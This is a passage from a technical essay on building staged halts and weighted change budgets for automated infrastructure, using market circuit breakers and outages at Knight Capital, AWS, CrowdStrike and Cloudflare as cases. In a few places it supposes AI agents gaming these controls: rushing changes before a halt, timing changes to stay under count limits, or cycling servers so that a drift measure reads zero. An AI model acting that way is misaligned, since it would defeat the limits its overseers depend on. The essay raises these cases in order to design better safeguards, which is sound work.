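The American halts of March 2020 look better. The World Federation of Exchanges studied all four using detailed trade and quote records. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. After trading resumed, returns steadied on average, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased. The federation has an interest in the answer because its members operate these halts, but it did report one unfavourable result. According to Markets Media, traders who supply liquidity by standing ready to buy and sell became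 more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* studies the same four halts using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. Volatility and the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, were higher immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall, although they made conditions worse at first.

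The federation's finding of lower trading costs and the other study's finding of wider spreads can both be true, because the studies use different baselines. A market can be calmer after a halt than it was just before, but still less calm than it would have been without the halt.

### Why the question remains open

Nobody can observe what would have happened on 9 March 2020 if trading had continued. Before-and-after comparisons are misleading because exchanges halt trading only at extreme moments, which are usually followed by calmer ones anyway. Difference-in-differences requires an unaffected group, but a market-wide halt affects every American stock, so researchers have to use other days or other markets for comparison.

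Observers have even drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts. The NYSE pointed out that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7 percent threshold for most of the remaining session, and took this as a sign that the halts were working. Kodres thought the halts had slowed the selling, but also that prices had accelerated towards the threshold, consistent with the magnet effect. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

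Laboratory experiments can supply the missing comparison. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002), in *Circuit Breakers With Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents*, ran experimental markets whose participants did not know whether others had inside information. In periods when nobody had any, the halts did not prevent unjustified price moves, apparently because participants wrongly inferred that others knew something. The paper concludes that halts "perform no useful function" in these markets. But the markets allocated shares efficiently under every rule, so halts had little room to improve them. A small experiment also can't reproduce overloaded clearing houses or investors who might lose their savings.

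More evidence should come from South Korea, whose main market halted more often in the first seven months of 2026 than the American market has since 1988.

Infrastructure operators are better placed than exchanges to test whether halts help, and they can do so before economists agree about trading halts. They can replay a recorded fault in a test system, once with the halt and once without, and compare the damage.

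### What infrastructure and markets have in common

Infrastructure and markets both contain machines that act faster than people can follow and that react to one another. Automatic sales set off further sales in the 2010 flash crash, much as Azure's automatic repairs set off further repairs in the leap-day outage.

Greenwald and Stein's point about missing information also applies to infrastructure. A program that repairs or adjusts part of a system usually works from local readings, much like an investor who sees a price but not the reason for it. Azure's host agents reported broken hardware because each one had data only from its own server. Staff who could look at many servers found the real cause, but they needed time.

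However, a trading halt can succeed even if nobody learns why prices fell, because traders can change their minds in 15 minutes and their new orders change the price. A software fault does not change during a pause. If Microsoft had used a timer to switch service healing back on during the leap-day outage, the software would have resumed spreading the failure. A timer can end a trading halt, but automation should restart only when someone has evidence that the cause is gone or can no longer spread.

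The Wednesday closures of 1968 are in some ways a better model for infrastructure than halts triggered by price moves. The exchanges closed because there were more trades than clerks could process. A change budget similarly limits the number of automated changes to what people can keep up with.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A market can close for a day without physical damage. Investors who wanted to sell may lose money, but they keep their shares. A power grid, however, has to match generation to consumption continuously, and a water plant has to keep up the pressure in its pipes. In Moser's comparison of trading halts with electrical circuit breakers, the engineer chooses between temporarily losing the use of a system and risking permanent damage to it. But even a temporary loss of power or water can do permanent harm at a hospital.

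The operator therefore needs to halt the automation while the service continues. Sifat and Mohamad describe a similar proposal for markets, made by Madhavan in 1992. The exchange would switch a troubled market from continuous trading to periodic auctions instead of stopping it. In infrastructure terms, the auctions would be a fallback mode, in which trading would continue more slowly and still produce the prices people need to judge the situation.

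A trading halt also stops most of the disturbance, because the exchange stops everyone at once and the trades themselves are the disturbance. But suspending one controller on a grid does not stop the storm or oscillation that the controller was responding to.

Whether a halt helps therefore depends on whether the automation is causing the trouble or containing it. In the leap-day outage, the automation was spreading the fault, so stopping it was right. If a batch of servers had really been breaking down, switching off service healing would have left customers' applications on dead machines. A count of failed servers would have reached the threshold in both cases, so it could not have distinguished them. This is the most serious objection to copying market halts, because an exchange never has to consider whether the trading it stops was protecting the market from something worse.

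The magnet effect carries over to infrastructure only in part, because it depends on traders who know the threshold and act in their own interest. An approaching halt did not make the Fabric Controller repair servers faster, and it would not make a simple pump controller act faster either.

People might rush to make changes before a halt. An engineer who knows that the week's change budget is almost used up has the same reason to hurry as Subrahmanyam's traders, and may push through a change that needed another day of testing. Customers who expect a cloud provider to block new deployments may rush to deploy first. An AI agent could also rush if it can see the budget and the halt would keep it from reaching its goal. Research on traders doesn't show how likely this is, but it gives designers a reason to test for it.

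Chen and colleagues' warning about old data therefore applies to some systems more than others. Logs from before the halt was introduced are a reasonable guide to how often a simple controller would reach the threshold. They are less reliable when the people or agents making the changes know about the threshold. The logs could underestimate the number of halts, but they could also overestimate it, because an engineer might hold back useful changes to avoid a halt.

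Halts may also make people less attentive, which requires no self-interest. Sifat and Mohamad cite a 1996 argument that informed traders may watch the market less closely if they know a halt will alert them to trouble. Control-room staff could easily watch their systems less closely for the same reason.

### Which lessons survive

The history of trading halts gives good reason to set thresholds far apart. In China, the index fell from the first threshold to the second in less than 7 minutes of trading on 4 January 2016 and in about a minute on 7 January. A wider gap gives traders less reason to rush. In infrastructure, a fault that can pass both thresholds in a minute turns a staged halt into an emergency stop, so the gap has to last long enough for someone to arrive, understand the problem and act.

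Linked systems also need to coordinate their halts. Moser describes how separate halts in the stock and futures markets added to the difficulties in each on 16 October 1989. Many stocks opened late because there were far more sellers than buyers. Without prices for those stocks, traders were unsure what the index was worth. This made index futures more likely to fall to their own limit, and that morning they did. When futures trading stops, some of the selling moves to the stock exchange and adds to the excess of sellers there.

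Work can move between parts of an infrastructure system in the same way. If one data centre stops accepting changes, the software that distributes work may send more of it to the others. Exchanges solve this by halting together, but an operator who halted every linked system could cause the outage that halts are meant to prevent. It is usually better to count changes across all the linked systems and to signal the others when one halts.

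The restart needs as much planning as the halt. The American market was more volatile immediately after trading resumed in 2020, even though exchanges have auctions designed for that moment. Those auctions can relieve much of the pressure by matching waiting sellers with waiting buyers. Restarting infrastructure is harder because postponed changes to a computer network usually pile up, as Microsoft's gateway updates did in September 2026, and the operator has to release them gradually.

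Finally, a designer should assume that a threshold will change behaviour wherever people or capable agents can see it. Keeping it secret is rarely practical, since staff have to know when they will be called, so choosing a different trigger may work better. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that the harmful side effects are weaker when a halt is based on volatility instead of the price level. Chen likewise advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading and not to rely on price alone. This is a reason to measure the effects of infrastructure changes as well as their number. An engineer or an agent can easily time changes to stay within a limit on their number, but has much less control over when those changes cause failures.

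## Decide what to count

A staged halt can count changes or their effects. Effects, such as failed servers, are closer to what the operator cares about, but they appear late. In the leap-day outage, the Fabric Controller had nothing to count for 75 minutes. A controller can count a change as a machine makes it, or just before. However, changes vary greatly in size, so the damage can be large while the count is still low.

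### Six possible counts

| Count | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Many small changes that add up | One very large change |
| Rate of changes | A program stuck in a fast loop | A fault that spreads slowly |
| Share of the system touched | A change sent everywhere at once | Repeated changes to the same few machines |
| Capacity removed | Loss of the servers, pumps or lines that carry the service | A bad setting on equipment that stays in service |
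| Repeated attempts at the same repair | A repair that doesn't work | A fault that moves from machine to machine |
| Distance from the last state a person approved | Gradual drift | Restarts, and changes that the system later reverses |

The number of changes depends on what the designer calls one change. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, tested early AI agents that managed virtual machines on Azure. One task was to switch a machine from the standard type to the "spot" type, which is cheaper but which Azure can take back. One agent used Terraform, a program that makes infrastructure match a written description. This agent had to edit only one attribute in the description, but Terraform then destroyed the machine and built a new one. Agents that used other interfaces had to save a copy of the machine, destroy the original and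 create the replacement as separate steps.

The same work can therefore count as one change or as three. Across all update tasks, the agent that wrote Python code needed 2 steps on average when it succeeded, while the agent that clicked through Azure's web portal needed 20. An agent's action count mostly reflects which interface it uses, so the counter should record what happens to the infrastructure instead.

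Even there, the same command can have very different effects. A command that sets how many copies of a program run can reduce them from ten to nine or from ten to none. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that the harm comes from the number given with such a command, and its sample rules forbid agents from setting that number to zero.

Distance from the last approved state avoids some of these problems. If a person has signed off a written description like Terraform's, a program can compare it with the real system and count the differences. An agent that changes a different setting each week will produce 52 differences in a year, even though no weekly or monthly count would look unusual. But restarts leave no difference to count. An agent could also take every server out of service in turn and put each one back, and the distance at the end would be zero.

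### Reclosers count attempts at the same repair

Power companies have long used automatic reclosers, which count their attempts to restore power to a line. When a fault occurs, a circuit breaker trips, meaning it opens and cuts the current. Most faults are temporary, such as those from lightning, so the recloser closes the breaker again after a short delay. If the fault is still there, the breaker trips again. After a set number of attempts, the recloser goes into lockout, and the line stays dead until someone closes the breaker.

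ABB (1995), an equipment manufacturer, describes a relay that tries to reclose a breaker up to four times, with default delays of 0.5, 3, 10 and 30 seconds, so the attempts slow down before they stop. After lockout, a person must close the breaker by hand or with a control switch.

Even this simple count needs an exact definition. In Schneider Electric's *Automatic Reclose Sequence*, the operator sets the number of trips, so a setting of 4 allows three reclosures. ABB's relay counts reclosures instead, so the same setting allows four. An engineer who copied the setting from one device to the other would change how many times the line could be reconnected to a fault.

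The recloser also needs a rule for when to reset its count to zero. Schneider Electric's device starts a timer when it recloses the line and finds no fault. The operator can set the timer from 3 to 180 seconds, and once it runs out, the next fault counts as the first trip of a new sequence. If a loose branch touches the line every four minutes, the count resets between faults even at the longest setting, and the breaker could trip about 15 times an hour without ever locking out.

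ABB's relay can also limit the number of reclosures over a longer period of up to 250 minutes, and raise an alarm when the lifetime total reaches a set figure. Both functions would detect the branch. The manual describes them as aids for monitoring and maintaining the breaker, and both are off by default.

A count of attempts also works only if each attempt is fairly harmless. On a hot, windy day, reconnecting a broken line can start a fire. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Electricity-caused fire* found that failed electrical equipment caused five of the 11 major fires that began in the Australian state of Victoria on 7 February 2009. One of these, at Kilmore East, killed 119 people. The commission recommended changes to reclosers as one of several interim measures while the state replaced its ageing lines.

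According to a database of the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, power companies were to switch off reclosing on single-wire rural lines for the six riskiest weeks of each fire season. On days when the authorities banned all fires, they were to allow only one attempt on the larger 22-kilovolt lines. The World Energy Council's *Victorian Bushfires* (2019) describes a later rollout of reclosers that, on the most dangerous days, allow a single shut-off before they disconnect the power. A routine repair can therefore become too dangerous to try when the fire risk is high.

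### Time windows and resets

Most counts need a time window, and the simplest is a fixed one. If an operator allows 100 changes a day and resets the count at midnight, a program could make 100 changes at 11:50 PM and another 100 at 12:10 AM without exceeding the limit. A sliding window, which always covers the last 24 hours, would block the second 100.

A sliding window still drops old changes from its count, so a program that makes 99 changes every day will never reach a limit of 100 per day, although it makes about 36,000 changes in a year. A designer should run both a short window to catch fast loops and a long one to catch slow accumulation. At least one count should return to zero only when a person signs off on the changes so far.

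The designer should ask what evidence shows that a repair worked. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes an agent that keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a failing database elsewhere. The paper proposes a limit on changes to each object, which would stop the agent after a few restarts, though it reports no measurements of how well this works. If each restart helped for ten minutes and the count reset after five minutes, the limit would never take effect, so the reset period has to be longer than the time a failed repair can look successful.

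What the count is attached to also matters. In the leap-day outage, the system counted timeouts per server, so the count restarted at zero each time a virtual machine moved. A count per virtual machine would have shown the same machine failing on one server after another.

### Knight Capital and the missing firm-wide limit

Small counts can each look acceptable even when their total is ruinous. Sahoo's drone example illustrates this with invented numbers, and Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, is a real case. A fault in its trading software cost it more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

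The software received orders from customers and split each one into smaller orders, which it sent to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares already traded, and it stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

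In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its servers in stages over several days. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, the signal switched on Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders after it had sent enough.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the program sending them. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The equivalent for infrastructure is the ratio of changes made to changes requested. This kind of comparison would have revealed Knight's fault almost immediately, and it works even when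 nobody knows how many changes to expect on a given day.

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, and one group had strategies that shut down automatically after losing too much. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. At a steady pace, those positions would have passed $2 million within about a second.

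The two positions also show why a count should not subtract changes in opposite directions. Together they came to $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was $350 million, about 5 percent of that total. Similarly, a controller that adds 500 servers and removes 500 others has made 1,000 changes, even though the total number of servers is the same.

Senior staff saw the large positions when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, so they had to know the limits by heart. The tool also lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, which is when a count is most needed. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well and increased the losses.

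Knight had an earlier warning. Between about 8:01 AM and the market's opening at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Counting rejected requests is easy and can reveal a fault before it does damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a similar count, under which a person takes over an incident after the agent has repeatedly asked for things that its rules forbid.

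### Several counts in one rule

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force and should have prevented the loss. It requires brokers to apply several automatic limits at once to the orders they send to exchanges (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker must limit the total for each customer and for the whole firm, with finer limits for particular securities or sectors where appropriate. It must also check the price and size of orders, one at a time or over a short period, and reject orders that appear to be duplicates.

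Each of these checks covers a gap left by another. Knight's small orders could pass a size limit, but a check for duplicates or a limit on the firm-wide total should have stopped them. The rule leaves the figures to the broker.

It also requires the broker to reject any order that would take the total past the limit, so the broker must calculate the new total before sending the order. Knight's monitoring tool added up trades only after they had happened. Checking first is even more valuable for infrastructure, because replacing a deleted database is harder than selling unwanted shares.

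Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule. Requiring the right counts evidently doesn't ensure that a company connects them to its systems. Knight had concluded from its own review that it complied with the rule.

### Amazon counts the capacity that remains

A single command can also do great damage. On 28 February 2017, an employee at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was investigating a slow billing system for S3, its storage service. Following an established procedure, the employee entered a command to remove a few servers but mistyped one of its inputs. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the command removed too many servers, including some that supported two other parts of S3, one that tracked where every stored object was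 and another that allocated space for new objects.

Both parts had to restart completely. AWS had not done this in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart took longer than expected. S3 was back to normal at 1:54 PM, more than four hours after the command at 9:37 AM.

AWS changed the tool so that it removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a part of S3 below the minimum capacity it needs. Slower removal gives people time to notice a mistake, and the minimum works even if nobody does. The minimum also needs no time window, because it depends only on how much capacity is left. A minimum also suits load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and stop using those that seem unhealthy.

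The minimum has to apply separately to each part of the system that can fail on its own. A removal could take a small share of all S3's servers but most of the servers in one essential part, so share of the whole system is a risky measure.

A person typed this command, so the change was not automated. But AWS put the limits in the tool, so they apply to any person or program that uses it. Microsoft's staff had no such limit in 2012, when they updated seven clusters at once.

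### A weighted change budget

An operator who wants one total for different kinds of change can give each kind a cost in points. Suppose an AI agent that manages a group of servers has a change budget of 100 points. Restarting a program costs 1 point, changing a setting on one machine costs 3, and removing capacity costs 5 for each percent. With $r$ restarts, $s$ settings and $c$ percent of capacity removed, the total is

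$$T = r + 3s + 5c$$

Deleting something that nobody can restore has no price. It halts the agent at once, whatever the total.

| Change | Points each | Amount so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Setting on one machine | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Capacity removed, per percent | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| All changes | | | 90 |

The agent now requests to remove another 2 percent of capacity. This would add 10 points and bring the total to 100, so the controller holds the request and calls a person. No single action was unusual. Under separate limits of 50 restarts, 25 settings and 15 percent of capacity, the agent could have continued, because it was well below each one. The weighted total triggers the hold because it adds the three kinds of change together.

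The person who answers the call should see the whole list, not just the figure of 100. Otherwise they are in the same position as Knight's staff, who could see a large total but not what it consisted of.

The operator also has to decide whether the agent regains points when it returns capacity to service. If it does, it could remove and return servers all day with no net loss of points, although each removal could go wrong. It is safer to deduct points for every removal without restoring them when the servers return, and to enforce a minimum capacity separately, as AWS does.

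The number of points a change uses should depend on how much of the system it reaches. If changing a setting counts as 3 points per command, an agent can alter a template that a thousand machines share and use only 3 points. If it counts as 3 points per machine, the same edit would use 3,000 points and halt the agent immediately. Counting points for each percent of capacity removed has a similar advantage, since an agent that splits a removal into small pieces uses the same total.

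The formula counts 100 restarts as 100 points whether they happen in a minute or over a month, so the budget also needs a rate limit. Agents that manage the same servers have to share one budget. Otherwise, ten agents with 100 points each could each use 50 points to remove 10 percent of the capacity, and together they would remove all of it with half their points left.

### Where the weights come from

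The weights in this example are illustrative. An operator could derive real ones from its own records of changes and incidents. For each kind of change $k$, it would count the changes made, $N_k$, and add up the harm they caused, $H_k$, for example in minutes of lost service. The weight is the average harm per change, relative to that of a restart:

$$w_k = \frac{H_k / N_k}{H_{\text{restart}} / N_{\text{restart}}}$$

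Suppose 100,000 restarts caused 20,000 minutes of lost service and 10,000 setting changes caused 6,000 minutes. On average, a setting change would then have caused 0.6 minutes of lost service, three times the 0.2 minutes caused by a restart.

The calculation is easy, but the data will usually be poor. Many incidents have several causes, and someone has to decide how much of the harm to assign to each. The worst incidents are also rare, so they may be missing from the records. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Its loss ten months later was about 60 times as large, so weights based on the first incident would have been far too low. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents by fixing only the exact problem each time.

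Operators can partly make up for this by including near misses and published accounts of failures elsewhere. They can also ask engineers how long each part of the system would take to restore, preferably after a rehearsal, since AWS misjudged the time for S3. An average is no use where a mistake would be permanent, so the example keeps deletions outside the budget.

Before relying on the weights, the operator should apply them to old logs and check whether the total would have risen before known incidents. If the total stays flat, the weights or the list of changes are wrong, and lowering the limit will not fix that. The operator may also need different weights for different conditions. Removing 2 percent of a water plant's pumping capacity matters much more during a heatwave than on a mild night, and a recloser's second attempt to re-energize a line is more dangerous when fire risk is high.

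## Set the thresholds and the size of each stage

Once an operator knows what to count, it has to choose the total that triggers the halt and how much of the system one change may reach at each stage. Both choices depend on how much damage an automated system can do before someone stops it.

### Damage before a stop

A fault goes on doing damage while people notice it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If the system makes $r$ changes a minute, the number of changes it makes in that time is

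$$D = r\,(t_1 + t_2 + t_3)$$

Here $t_1$ is the detection delay, $t_2$ the decision delay and $t_3$ the stopping delay, all in minutes. Suppose a controller makes six changes a minute, and staff need 10 minutes to notice a fault, 15 to decide on a halt and 5 to carry it out. The controller makes 6 × 30 = 180 changes before it stops.

A change budget of 25 limits the controller to 25 changes, however slowly staff respond. The controller would use it up in just over four minutes. The limit holds only if the controller checks the budget before each change. If a separate program counts the changes afterwards and takes two minutes to stop the controller, another 12 changes get through.

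The operator should base the budget on how much loss it can tolerate. If a cluster has 40 spare servers and each change can disable at most one, a budget of 25 changes leaves at least 15 spares. A budget based on the controller's normal activity may allow more damage than the system can absorb, even though it avoids interruptions.

### How large a stage has to be

A budget of 25 changes gives no protection if the first change reaches every machine. A staged rollout limits each change's reach, but the operator needs to know how many units, such as servers or pump controllers, a stage must contain to reveal a fault.

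Suppose a fault hits each unit independently with probability $p$. One unit escapes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ units in a stage escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one of them reveals the fault is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, a stage of 100 units has a 63 percent chance of revealing the fault, and a stage of 299 has a 95 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires about $3/p$ units, so detecting a fault that affects one server in a thousand with that probability takes a stage of about 3,000 servers.

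AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends starting each wave of a release with a single server or similar unit, and making the waves larger as confidence grows. A single server would reveal the 1 percent fault only 1 percent of the time, but it can catch faults that break every server while putting only one machine at risk. The table shows how later stages catch rarer faults when an operator with 10,000 servers releases an imaginary change to 10 of them, then 100 more, then 1,000 more, and then the rest.

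| Share of servers the fault hits | Found in the first 10 | Found by 110 | Found by 1,110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 67% |

The rarest fault has a one in three chance of reaching the whole system, but it would then break only about ten servers. That's tolerable for ordinary servers, but not if one of the ten controls the only pump that supplies a hospital.

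The formula also assumes that servers fail only because of the release. Suppose 1 percent of servers fail on an ordinary day. In a stage of 100 servers, at least one would then fail 63 percent of the time even if the release had no fault, so stopping at the first failure would block most good releases. Stopping at the fourth would block only about 2 percent of them, but it would catch a fault that doubled the failure rate to 2 percent just 14 percent of the time. In a stage of 1,000 servers, stopping at the 16th failure would block about 5 percent of good releases and catch the same fault about 85 percent of the time.

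*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty. Meta's checks usually compare the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same period, which removes the effect of daily peaks in traffic. Engineers can also switch a check off for the smallest stages, where its result would be mostly due to chance.

Many infrastructure operators don't have 1,000 similar units. If a fault affects 1 percent of pumps, a water plant with three pumps would have about a 3 percent chance of detecting it even if it changed all three. Changing one pump first is still worthwhile because it catches faults that affect most units. For rarer faults, the plant has to rely on tests and on evidence from other plants with the same equipment.

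### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called a sensor that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows sensors a configuration file with new patterns to look for, and the file made Windows crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company reverted the file at 05:27.

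Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Over those 78 minutes, that averages roughly 109,000 devices a minute. Many of them ran critical services, and the outage grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals. As in Amazon's S3 outage, the share of machines affected was a poor guide to the harm.

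CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between the definition of this type of pattern, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. When a new pattern required the sensor to check field 21, the sensor read past the end of its data and crashed the machine. The mismatch dated from February, but all the earlier tests and releases had put a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21, so no sensor had looked for the missing value. The program that checked new files before release was also written for 21 values.

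CrowdStrike had relied on that program, a stress test in March, and four earlier releases of the same type, all of which had succeeded. Even if each release had a 50% chance of failing, all four would succeed one time in 16. The four releases also could not have revealed this fault, because none of them used field 21.

A first stage would very probably have revealed the fault. An affected sensor crashed its machine the next time Windows notified it of a certain kind of communication between programs, so $p$ was presumably close to 1. Even if each machine had only a 50 percent chance of crashing while someone was watching, a stage of ten would have had a 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one crash. All ten would have had to be Windows machines with affected sensors, though, because Macs, Linux machines and Windows machines with older sensors did not crash.

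The monitoring also has to treat missing reports as failures, because a crashed machine stops reporting. The number of sensors connected to CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week. Worldwide, that variation would hide the loss of a few thousand machines, but the same loss would be obvious in a stage of 10,000. At Meta, whoever writes a check can specify what should happen when data are missing.

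CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage its configuration files, which went out 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. The faulty configuration file crashed machines as thoroughly as faulty code would have, although companies often treat configuration as less dangerous.

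CrowdStrike has since changed this. Its vice president Adam Meyers told a House subcommittee, SecurityWeek reported, that configuration files now go to successively larger groups of machines, and that the company can withdraw them if problems appear. CrowdStrike waits between groups and collects data on the effects. *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure, or keep a machine on a particular version of the files. A hospital can therefore update its office computers first.

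### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers websites and protects them from attack. Its two outages illustrate the three delays.

The fault on 18 November 2025 was in a file that helps Cloudflare's network recognise automated visitors. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every server without human approval. A change to database permissions made the program list many entries twice (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally had about 60 entries, but the new version exceeded the server software's limit of 200, and the software that handles web traffic failed.

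Releasing a change in stages does little good if its output goes everywhere at once. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, so the program produced a bad file only when it happened to query an updated part of the database. Good and bad files alternated, and the whole network recovered and failed again. This made the outage harder to understand, and staff suspected an attack.

On 5 December Cloudflare released a change in stages to protect its customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so staff switched the tool off, using a system that reaches the whole network within seconds. This exposed a years-old bug that affected customers who account for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, according to the company's second report, Cloudflare (2025).

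| Outage | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 3 minutes | 173 minutes | 6 minutes | 182 minutes |
| 5 December | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 minute | 25 minutes |

These figures come from the timelines in the two reports, counted from the first errors in November and from the release in December. The decision delay ends when staff stopped or reversed the change. Cloudflare's later plan lists the November failure as lasting about two hours and ten minutes. Detection was fast both times, so better alarms would have saved at most three minutes. The November program would have rebuilt the file about 35 times before staff stopped it.

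A limit on how many servers each file could reach before a check would have helped. The program normally made 288 files a day and one bad file was enough, so a budget on the number of files would not have helped. The limit of 200 entries was sensible but in the wrong place. If the program had checked the file against that limit before publishing it, the file would never have left the database.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan that followed, acknowledges that the company had released software in monitored stages but not configuration. Cloudflare had told customers two weeks before the December outage that it would fix this, but the work was still unfinished when the outage happened. By May 2026 it had built a system that groups configuration changes into packages, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if the network's health declines. In one part of the network,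 Cloudflare sends changes to customers on its free plan first.

Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible, but it depends on which customers are in the first stage. The December bug affected only customers who had a particular set of rules and whose traffic still went through the older version of its software, so a first stage made up only of customers on the newer version would have passed.

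### What waiting time adds

The length of the wait after each stage matters as much as the stage's size, because the formula for stages assumes that a faulty unit fails while someone is watching. In the leap-day outage, the first servers took 75 minutes to report a fault, so a check after an hour would have found nothing wrong.

Some slow faults strike at random, for instance when a rare kind of request arrives. If each unit has a small chance $\lambda$ of failing in any hour, a stage of $n$ units reveals the fault within $w$ hours with probability

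$$1-e^{-\lambda n w}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1 percent, 100 servers have a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault in the first hour and a 95 percent chance within 30 hours. A thousand servers would reach 95 percent in three hours. An operator can therefore make up for a small stage by waiting longer.

This doesn't work for a fault with a fixed delay, such as a memory leak that crashes a program after six hours. All the servers in the stage will look healthy at five hours, whether there are ten or ten thousand. The wait has to be longer than the delay, which the operator usually doesn't know.

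The Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025 was of this kind. Tiwari and colleagues explain that servers loaded the new configuration data, reported success, and only then deleted the old data. The crash came during the deletion, after Microsoft's system had saved the faulty configuration as the version to return to in an emergency. Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits. It also made servers finish all the processing before they report success, so that faults of this kind show within 10 seconds. Where engineers can do this, it's better than a longer wait, because it removes a delay whose length they would otherwise have to guess.

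Operators can also use the evidence from one stage, instead of a fixed waiting time, to decide when to start the next. After the gateway failures of September 2026, Microsoft plans to update the second gateway of a redundant pair only after the first has fully restored its configuration. It also plans to resume paused updates in stages.

Waiting between stages delays changes. Microsoft releases Azure Front Door's own software over two to three weeks, and security data that all customers share over stages with more than 12 hours of waiting. Customers' configuration changes used to reach the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, and both October outages came from such changes. After the outages, these changes took about 45 minutes, and Microsoft intended to shorten that time once it had added other safeguards.

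Long waits also make releases overlap. If CrowdStrike took a full day to release each of its 10 to 12 daily files, about that many releases would be in progress at any moment, and staff who saw a machine fail would first have to work out which file caused the failure.

Security companies also have a reason to deploy quickly, since attackers exploit a new vulnerability within hours. Delay is a real risk, but the two Cloudflare outages don't support sending every change everywhere at once. The December change that broke the network only switched off a testing tool and could have waited. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. A sensible rule would let a named person shorten the waits for an urgent change while keeping at least a small first stage. For the CrowdStrike file, a first stage of ten minutes might have been enough.

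The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staged configuration makes little sense for smaller companies because it takes a lot of work and slows product development. That is fair for a company whose failure would inconvenience a few thousand users, but less convincing for a small utility, because a town may depend on one plant and releasing a change to one pump first doesn't require elaborate software.

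### False halts and late halts

During a rollout or in normal operation, the controller has to distinguish a rise in failures caused by a fault from one caused by chance. A lower threshold halts the change sooner when there is a fault, but also causes more halts when there isn't one.

A threshold on each period's failures misses a moderate rise that persists. The cumulative-sum test, long used in factory quality control, adds up the excess instead:

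$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the number of failures in period $t$, $k$ is an allowance for normal failures, and $S_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero. The system halts when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $L$. The total can't fall below zero, so a long stretch with few failures can't hide a later fault.

Suppose a group of servers normally has 2 failures every ten minutes, and the operator wants to catch a rise to 4. The operator sets $k$ to 3, halfway between the two, and $L$ to 5. A fault begins in the fifth ten-minute period.

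| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
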